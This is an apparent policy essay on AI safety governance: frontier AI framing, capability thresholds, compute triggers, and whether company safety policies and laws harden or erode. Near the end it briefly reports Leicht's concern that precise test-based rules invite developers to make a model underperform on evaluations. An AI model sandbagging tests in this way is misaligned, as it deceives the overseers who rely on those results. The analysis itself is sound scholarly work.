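One defence is that people need a term for the most advanced models. *What term to use for AI in different policy contexts* recommends "frontier AI", but warns that models behind the frontier can be dangerous too. *Safety cases for frontier AI* (2024) justifies the focus by arguing that these systems are among the most likely to cause severe harm and are unusually difficult to assess.

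The history of the word only partly supports the critics. The word may well have made the companies sound like pioneers, but legislators in California and New York used it to identify the companies they wanted to regulate. If it encouraged people to leave AI developers alone, the effect was too weak to prevent those laws. The critics have a better case about who chose the agenda, because the British government adopted a definition from outside and built a taskforce around it.

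Siméon Campos, a founder of the non-profit SaferAI, objects to using capability thresholds in place of ordinary risk management. In other dangerous industries, companies are supposed to decide how much risk is acceptable, estimate the likelihood and severity of each kind of accident, and then choose protections. AI developers began with a list of capabilities instead. Two models equally able to help make a pathogen would cross the same threshold, although the risks would be very different if one were offered to 100 vetted laboratories and the other to 100 million anonymous users.

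Developers can reply that the threshold is only where the assessment begins. According to Samadi, OpenAI's advisory group then considers the risk that remains after safeguards, and Google DeepMind does something similar before accepting a risk. This seems a reasonable answer to the example of the two companies, since their safeguards would include controls on access. But it doesn't answer the complaint that no one has said how much remaining risk is too much. It also doesn't help with a danger missing from the list of abilities, because the assessment might never begin.

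An opinion piece from AlgoSoc, a Dutch research programme, rejects the focus on capability more completely. It argues that software becomes unsafe when it is too complex for anyone to understand what it should do and vouch for its quality. On this view, a model could be dangerous without being especially capable, and a test of its best performance would miss the problem.

The last group of critics thinks the framing looks for the wrong kind of event. *AI Safety* (2024) warns that racist policing algorithms, discriminatory insurance pricing and software that keeps gig workers' pay low could all pass as "safe AI". *Instrumental succession* places the danger in a gradual transfer of agency to AI. It argues that current models have no final goals of their own and mostly serve their users' goals. If people hand over decisions one at a time, and each step seems sensible, a model may never cross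 a threshold.

The Berlin non-profit AlgorithmWatch adds that prioritizing extreme risks can look neutral because hardly anyone disagrees about human survival, but it still draws attention away from other harms. *What Is AI Safety?* (2025) proposes fixing this by counting any work that aims to prevent or reduce harm from AI as AI safety. Bias, misinformation and privacy would then belong to the same field as catastrophic risk.

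Defenders can answer that a narrow rule does not imply that other harms are unimportant. Lenhart and colleagues consider the executive order's definition well suited to laws about weapons and cyberattacks but unsuitable for workplace discrimination or surveillance, which other kinds of law address. In the Knight First Amendment Institute's *Anticipatory AI Ethics*, the philosopher Seth Lazar defends looking ahead against the concern that it distracts from present harms, as long as people stay humble about what they know and consider only futures they can understand reasonably well today.

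This division of labour works for discrimination, which was illegal in many settings long before AI developers wrote frameworks. Rights groups complained, however, that the executive order left discrimination to weaker rules. The division works less well for gradual loss of human control or for harm spread across many companies' models, which other laws often don't cover.

The July 2026 attack on Hugging Face also helped defenders of the existing vocabulary and framing, because "cyberattack" and "loss of control" were already on the standard list. Hall would expect a framing to change after failures it cannot explain, but the existing framing had predicted this one.

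### Did new words change any duties?

People have changed the vocabulary several times since 2023, with very different consequences.

In February 2026 Anthropic made the most important change of framing, from the risk of its own models to the risk created by the whole industry. This was its main argument for dropping its implied commitment to pause. It also introduced Risk Reports, which cover several models together, whereas a system card, the report that accompanies a release, covers one. So a partial change of framing accompanied a change of duties, although the new framing may have been a justification for a change that competition would have forced anyway.

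OpenAI began using the language of systemic risk in its Frontier Governance Framework in May 2026. Samadi describes this as a translation of OpenAI's earlier work into more legal terms. The framework includes new reports because American and European laws call for them, so the legal duty probably came before the vocabulary.

The British government renamed its AI Safety Institute the AI Security Institute in February 2025 and said the institute would not focus on bias or freedom of speech. In June 2025 the American government turned its AI Safety Institute into the Center for AI Standards and Innovation. The international network of such institutes has since become the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation, and Science, although Sexton still used its old name in May 2026.

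These changes replaced the field's most prominent word, but officials kept much of the old framing. The American centre still tests models and works with developers that volunteer. The British institute narrowed its focus towards the severe risks that company frameworks already emphasised. Neither renaming could change what developers had to do, because the institutes had no power to impose duties.

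In September 2026 the White House called its voluntary agreement with six technology companies an accord on "super intelligence", and used the same phrase for a planned dialogue with China. The Chinese government's statement referred only to a dialogue on AI. The phrase came from the industry. Sexton had noted in May that the leading laboratories were describing their work as a transition to superintelligence, meaning AI that exceeds human abilities.

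The accord's measures, such as internal controls and outside auditors, are ordinary and would make just as much sense for "frontier AI". No American law yet makes a duty depend on whether a system is superintelligent. The change of wording would begin to matter if governments adopted the limits that Altman and Brockman have proposed on how far AI may exceed human abilities, because someone would then have to define "superintelligent".

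The World Internet Conference's report of November 2026 changes the content of the framing more than any of these new names do. Its contributors include Alibaba, Baidu, Huawei and Tencent as well as British and French researchers. They divide the risks into five groups, one of which covers slow effects on employment, education and how people think. They consider crime, unreliable information and failures of critical systems the most pressing, and say that the conditions for a catastrophe are still poorly understood. They still recommend tests for dangerous capabilities and thresholds set in advance for harms that would be hard to reverse, though the report puts no duties on anyone.

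### Agreement or lock-in

It is hard to tell from shared wording whether people are stuck with a framing or agree with it. Zhang and colleagues argue that China, Europe and American states are independently reaching similar conclusions about catastrophic risk. Chinese guidance from 2025 mentions weapons of mass destruction and loss of control, and a framework from the Shanghai AI Laboratory and Concordia AI sets "yellow lines" for early warning and "red lines" for unacceptable risk. If people in different political systems arrived at the same list independently, the list probably reflects real dangers.

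But they were not fully independent. A Chinese government-affiliated institute refers to European, British and company frameworks, and the Shanghai framework appeared almost two years after Anthropic's first policy. Zhang and colleagues also want Chinese regulators to require such frameworks, which gives them a reason to stress how well the idea fits.

Exact wording helps a little in identifying lock-in. American drafters clearly copied the phrase about 10^26 operations from one text to the next, whereas the Chinese yellow and red lines express a similar idea in different words. Copying shows where a phrase came from, but not why the drafter kept it. A drafter may copy a definition because it is good, because it saves time or because a different one would cause trouble for companies that operate in both places, and only the last reason resembles lock-in.

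Better evidence of lock-in would be a failed attempt to change the framing by people with the power to change it. Rights and labour groups criticised the American executive order for building its main category around national security, and some participants in the European code wanted a broader view of systemic risk. They did not get all they wanted, but other people preferred the narrower focus, so this looks more like a lost argument than lock-in, where people cannot leave an arrangement that nobody wants.

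The European code's rule on capability tiers comes closest to locking in the framing. In 2024 a company could meet the Seoul commitments with thresholds based on risk estimates. Signatories of the code can still make such estimates, but they must also keep their capability tiers until someone redrafts the code.

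## Whether worriers and skeptics are arguing about different layers

In July 2024, Dominik Hermle and Anton Leicht predicted that AI companies would "easily" discard their safety policies once the policies became inconvenient, according to Model Republic's *AI companies are testing the limits of their own safety commitments*. A year later, Leicht warned in *A Moving Target* that regulating AI comprehensively too early could "calcify misguided barriers". These views are compatible because a company controls its own policy but not the law.

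Other disagreements about lock-in might disappear in a similar way. A skeptic could point to thresholds that companies have revised several times, and a worrier could point to a compute trigger that three states have adopted. Both would be right, because the skeptic is talking about parameters and the worrier about architecture. This would explain the real dispute only if the two sides have been making claims about different layers.

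### Fears that rules will harden

Holden Karnofsky helped METR develop the idea of responsible scaling policies in 2023. In the Carnegie Endowment's *If-Then Commitments for AI Risk Reduction* (2024), he called them if-then commitments because a model's abilities determine which protections it needs. He saw the early versions as prototypes for regulation and thought that in about two years governments might be able to require the ones that worked. But in 2024 he thought it was probably too early to prescribe specific commitments, and that many of the tests and protections then in use could look ill-conceived after another year or two of learning.

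*From Principles to Rules* (Schuett, Anderljung and colleagues, 2024) suggests that policymakers deciding when to make a legal requirement more specific should consider how well the risk is understood, whether it is clear what would reduce it, how much companies need legal certainty, and how far companies' interests match the public's. Poor understanding of the risk favors a general principle, while a conflict between companies' interests and the public's favors a specific rule or close oversight.

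They think reporting rules can already be quite specific, because governments know roughly what information to ask for and companies have reasons to withhold it. But they think a requirement to have a safety framework should stay abstract for now, because specific rules can quickly go out of date and legislation usually takes the longest to update.

They expect AI rules to become more specific over time, but this isn't inevitable. American nuclear regulators began with detailed requirements and started moving towards principles in the 1990s, after the detailed rules had proved burdensome and failed to prevent accidents such as Three Mile Island.

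Leicht's main evidence is the EU's AI Act. Its drafters first focused on how AI systems were used, then added thresholds for training compute when general-purpose models became important. Developers then began improving capabilities by using more compute after training, so the new provisions fitted badly too. This shows that legislators repeatedly chose the wrong thing to regulate, but also that they could change course, at least before the law was final. The code of practice later allowed further adjustment.

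*Governing AI Beyond the Pretraining Frontier* (2025) makes a more conditional version of the argument. If developers stop getting most of their gains from larger pretraining runs, rules that rely on those runs will need significant changes.

Two other works raise broader concerns about lock-in. *Why do we need social singularity?* (2026) uses the term "foundational imprints" for early technical and governance choices that leave lasting traces in later models, and cites OpenAI's and Anthropic's published frameworks as examples. On this view, a company could rewrite its framework and still have models shaped by the old one. *Intelligent Cause Prioritisation?* (2026) focuses on Africa, where decisions about standards and governance relationships could shape AI for years, yet only one African country belongs to the international network of AI safety institutes.

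### Fears that company promises are too weak

Karnofsky later joined Anthropic and led the February 2026 rewrite of its Responsible Scaling Policy. He defended the rewrite partly by arguing that the old policy had become too hard to change. He had expected companies to keep revising such policies, but many people treated the first version as a binding promise and any loosening as dishonourable. He began pushing for the change in February 2025, and it took a year of effort. If he had foreseen this, he would have proposed a much less ambitious policy at the start.

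*The Path for Federal Frontier AI Governance*, from the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI), describes the opposite problem. Over two years, each of the three leading developers retreated from its safety commitments or worked around them, and no external standard prevented this. Hermle and Leicht had expected something like this, reasoning that the investors and computing providers that fund very expensive training runs would not tolerate commitments that reduced their returns.

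Williams and Freund partly share both concerns. They warn that the industry "shouldn't settle prematurely" on one approach, but they also fear that other companies will copy Anthropic's loosening. These concerns are compatible, because someone can want frameworks to keep changing and still object to particular changes.

### People who want early rules to last

Some people accept that early rules may last and see this as a reason to make them. Wildeford, in *The promises and perils of voluntary commitments for AI safety*, describes how practices that work "crystallize" into industry standards, which governments can make binding. *Mutually Assured Deregulation* (2025) argues that early AI governance creates network effects, in which safety standards attract talent and investment, and international agreements make cooperation easier. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025), which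 the state's governor commissioned after vetoing SB 1047, says that early choices shape long-term outcomes and that the chance to set effective rules may not last.

None of these authors says outright that people worry too much about lock-in. Salib (2025) comes closest, in *For AI Safety Regulation, a Bird in the Hand Is Worth Many*. Critics of New York's original RAISE Act and California's SB 1047 had objected to vague terms, scarce auditors and poorly resourced enforcement. Salib thought such objections could apply to almost any law. He wanted New York to pass its imperfect bill, because Congress could still override state laws if bad ones began to spread.

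Laura Caroli compares nine sets of rules and proposals, including six state bills, in *Toward a Federal Framework*, published by the Center for Strategic and International Studies, a Washington think tank. She finds that they generally allow updates to their compute thresholds.

The table sorts these claims. The layers are an interpretation, because none of the authors divides rules into parameters, architecture and framing.

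| Who | Claim | Layer | Document | Period | Evidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Karnofsky, for the Carnegie Endowment | Probably too early to require specific commitments | Parameters, architecture | Law | 2024 to about 2026 | Young science of testing |
| Schuett and colleagues | Specific rules can quickly go out of date | Parameters, architecture | Law | First years of regulation | Theory of regulation; nuclear power |
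| Leicht | Comprehensive rules could fix mistakes in place | Architecture | Law | 2025 | AI Act, SB 1047 |
| Ball and Ramakrishnan | Updating a compute threshold will not keep it accurate | Architecture | Law | From 2024 | Reasoning models such as o1 |
| *Why do we need social singularity?* | Early choices leave traces in later models | Mixed | Company frameworks and training | Long term | Theory |
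| *Intelligent Cause Prioritisation?* | Today's decisions will shape AI for years | Framing, architecture | International standards | Long term | Africa's small role |
| Williams and Freund | Industry should not settle on one approach too soon | Architecture | Company policy | 2026 | Changing abilities and risks |
| Karnofsky, on the rewrite | Old commitments were too hard to revise | Architecture | Company policy | 2023–2026 | His own experience |
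| Hermle and Leicht, in Model Republic | Companies will easily drop inconvenient policies | Architecture | Company policy | From 2024 | Pressure from funders |
| ARI | Leading developers have retreated from commitments | Mixed | Company policy | 2024–2026 | Record of three companies |
| Wildeford | Good practices harden into standards | Architecture | Company practice, then law | No dates | General pattern |
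| *Mutually Assured Deregulation* | Early rules bring lasting advantages | Architecture | Law, treaties | From 2025 | Weapons and biotechnology |
| *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* | Chance to set effective rules may pass | Architecture | Law | From 2025 | Internet governance |
| Salib | Congress could still override bad state laws | Architecture | State law | From 2025 | Federal preemption |
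| CSIS | Most rules allow updated compute thresholds | Parameters | Mostly law | To June 2026 | Nine texts |

Most authors who fear hardening write about law, while those who fear instability write about company policy. The main exception is Karnofsky, whose 2026 complaint is about a company document.

### When two claims conflict

Two claims about lock-in conflict only if they concern the same layer, the same kind of document and the same period. For example, Karnofsky's view in 2024 that it was too early to require specific commitments does not contradict a claim that legislators should require them in 2027. Claims that match in all three respects may still be compatible.

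Caroli says legislators might need to update a compute threshold, either because models at 10^26 FLOP cause no serious incidents for months, which would justify raising it to 10^27, or because smaller models become capable enough to need covering. Ball and Ramakrishnan, by contrast, argue that training compute will become a worse proxy for risk even if competent officials update the threshold constantly.

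Both claims are about law in roughly the same period, but one concerns a parameter and the other architecture. Suppose a developer uses a very large model to discover a more efficient design, then trains a new model with that design below the threshold. Lowering the threshold to catch the new model would also catch many weaker models that use older designs. Separating the layers resolves this kind of dispute, because Caroli can be right that the figure is easy to revise while Ball and Ramakrishnan are right that revising it doesn't fix the trigger.

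Karnofsky thinks Anthropic's old commitments were too hard to revise, whereas Hermle and Leicht expected companies to discard such commitments easily. The disagreement is real, because both sides are discussing the same layer, company policy on what to do when a model becomes dangerous. Hermle and Leicht's 2024 prediction also covers the period in which Anthropic rewrote its policy.

The rewrite gives each side some support. Anthropic dropped its implied commitment to pause when its leaders thought their models might soon reach the thresholds that would trigger a pause, much as Hermle and Leicht had predicted. But the change took a year, so it doesn't seem to have been easy. Karnofsky also believes the old policy pushed Anthropic to protect its models against jailbreaks more strongly than it otherwise would have.

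They also disagree about how hard it should be to change a company's promises. Karnofsky wants some resistance to revision, but less than he encountered, because a binding commitment based on wrong predictions can force a company to do the wrong thing. ARI worries that companies can abandon good commitments when keeping them is expensive. Making a policy harder to change reduces the second risk but increases the first.

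A company could reduce this conflict by making its firmest promises ones that are unlikely to prove mistaken. Williams and Freund suggest that Anthropic could have committed to a minimum level of staffing or investment for its safety goals, or to board approval before it deploys models above a certain capability level. Such promises are easier to keep than a promise to pause, so the company has less reason to drop them, but they also restrain it less.

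Better evidence would come from cases where the two accounts predict different things. It would favor Hermle and Leicht's view if a company quickly dropped a burdensome duty that its own safety staff still supported, and Karnofsky's if a company remained stuck for years with a duty that nearly everyone involved thought was harmful. The 2026 rewrite fits neither case, because people disagreed about whether the old commitment was good.

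Salib and Leicht could agree on much of what New York should do, though they seem far apart. Within weeks of each other in 2025, Salib urged New York to pass a law at once and Leicht argued that nobody knew enough to regulate AI comprehensively. Both claims are about the architecture of law in the same period, so they could conflict. But the bill Salib was defending left companies to choose their own safeguards, and Leicht supported transparency rules and opposed a ban on state AI laws.

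They differ more over how easily legislators could correct a mistake. Salib relied on Congress's power to override state laws. But shortly before Leicht wrote, the Senate voted 99–1 to drop a proposed moratorium on state AI laws, and Caroli reports that the Trump administration was still trying to override them in March 2026. Congress may therefore find it harder to override state laws than Salib implied, although nobody has yet tried to override a state AI law that most people think is bad.

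Salib also expected other states to copy a good law instead of writing incompatible ones. He seems to have been right, since Illinois followed California's model and a Massachusetts bill uses the same thresholds. But wide copying can make a shared rule harder to replace, as with the 10^26 figure.

### What the layers leave unsettled

Distinguishing between layers resolves one of the three disputes. The other two remain at least partly open, even though both sides are talking about architecture. In many apparent disputes, including the one between Leicht's own two warnings, the kind of document matters more than the layer. The hypothesis that people are talking past each other is therefore partly right, but layers are only a small part of the explanation.

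Sorting the claims also doesn't show whether anyone can change architecture in time. Leicht doubts that officials will get enough warning. Watching how companies use computing would not have revealed the shift to reasoning models, because the same chips can serve many methods. If officials waited for effects on jobs or economic growth to appear in statistics, a sudden jump in ability might do harm first. Even a law that is fairly easy to amend could be changed too late if nobody recognised the problem soon enough.

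Conditional rules are one possible answer, because legislators can pass them before they know when the danger will arrive. Karnofsky hoped that if-then commitments could eventually become laws of this kind. Leicht objects that companies won't know when a rule applies if its condition is vague, and that a precise test encourages developers to manipulate the result, for instance by making a model underperform. He adds that politicians get little credit for a law that does nothing at first.

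This is a strong objection to conditions that depend on today's tests, and Anthropic's trouble with its own thresholds supports it. But better tests may become possible, so both men might have been right about 2025 and still disagree about 2030.

Governments can also act without a new statute. In June 2026, according to ARI, the Trump administration effectively restricted Anthropic's most capable models and asked OpenAI to delay GPT-5.6, creating something close to a licensing system. Caroli reports that the government used an export control directive to block people who were not American citizens from accessing the Anthropic models. A government that legislates slowly may therefore still act quickly in an emergency, though the executive can presumably lift such restrictions just as quickly.

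Distinguishing between layers helps least in deciding whether a persistent framing is a mistake. Two people could agree that the usual list of dangers will last for decades but disagree about whether it should. *Intelligent Cause Prioritisation?* argues that governance frameworks "are not neutral" and warns that African countries could come to depend on governance designed elsewhere. Caroli notes that people from the Global South were absent from the process in which American and European rules developed together. A framing could suit everyone who helped write it and still leave out problems that matter elsewhere.

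Karnofsky acknowledged in 2024 that the risks then getting attention might not be the most important ones, but he argued that some protections, such as security that prevents model theft, would help against many dangers, including ones nobody had thought of. This is a good reason not to panic about an imperfect list of risks. But it doesn't help much with harm that builds up through many small incidents, for which Karnofsky himself thought if-then commitments might be unsuitable.

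Some of the remaining dispute is about whether hardening is good. *The California Report* and Leicht both say early choices can have lasting effects. The report treats this as a reason to build oversight in early, and Leicht as a reason to wait before passing comprehensive rules. Even if they agreed on which layer each clause belongs to, they could still disagree about whether a flawed rule is worse than no rule.

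### Whether the layers can be drawn to suit both sides

One possible objection is that the layered account succeeds only because its categories are flexible. A defender could call any part of a company's framework shallow if it changes and deep if it stays the same. Worriers would then always be right about the deep parts and skeptics about the shallow ones. The claim that deep parts are harder to change would be true by definition and explain nothing.

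Anthropic's pause commitment, for example, looks like architecture because it determines what staff must do when safeguards are not ready. But someone who wanted to show that architecture is locked in could make the claim impossible to refute by saying that Anthropic only relaxed a condition, which sounds like a parameter, and that the real architecture is the company's right to judge itself.

Analysts should define the layers before looking at what changed, by asking what else has to change when someone alters a part. The theory can then fail, and in some cases it has. The 8% capital ratio is plainly a parameter, yet it outlasted most of the banking rules around it. Anyone allowed to redraw the layers afterward could have saved the theory by calling the ratio part of the framing.

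This is only a partial defence, because the test leaves doubtful cases and anyone who codes past revisions already knows which parts survived. In Anthropic's changelog, whether architecture changed less often than parameters or equally often depends on how the doubtful entries are coded. A coder biased towards one side could therefore produce a pattern that isn't there.

A fairer study would give today's frameworks and laws to several people who had not followed the debate. Each person would independently sort every clause into a layer and record the answers before the documents were revised again. Two people guessing at random among three equally likely layers would agree about a third of the time, so the sorters would have to agree much more often than that for the categories to be useful. Researchers could then wait a few years and count the changes in each layer, separately for company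 policies and laws.

If the layers matter in the way Hall's account suggests, we should expect California to revise SB 53's figure of 10^26 FLOP before it abandons training compute as the trigger. This prediction will have failed if the legislature replaces compute with a test based on research spending while the figure is still 10^26.
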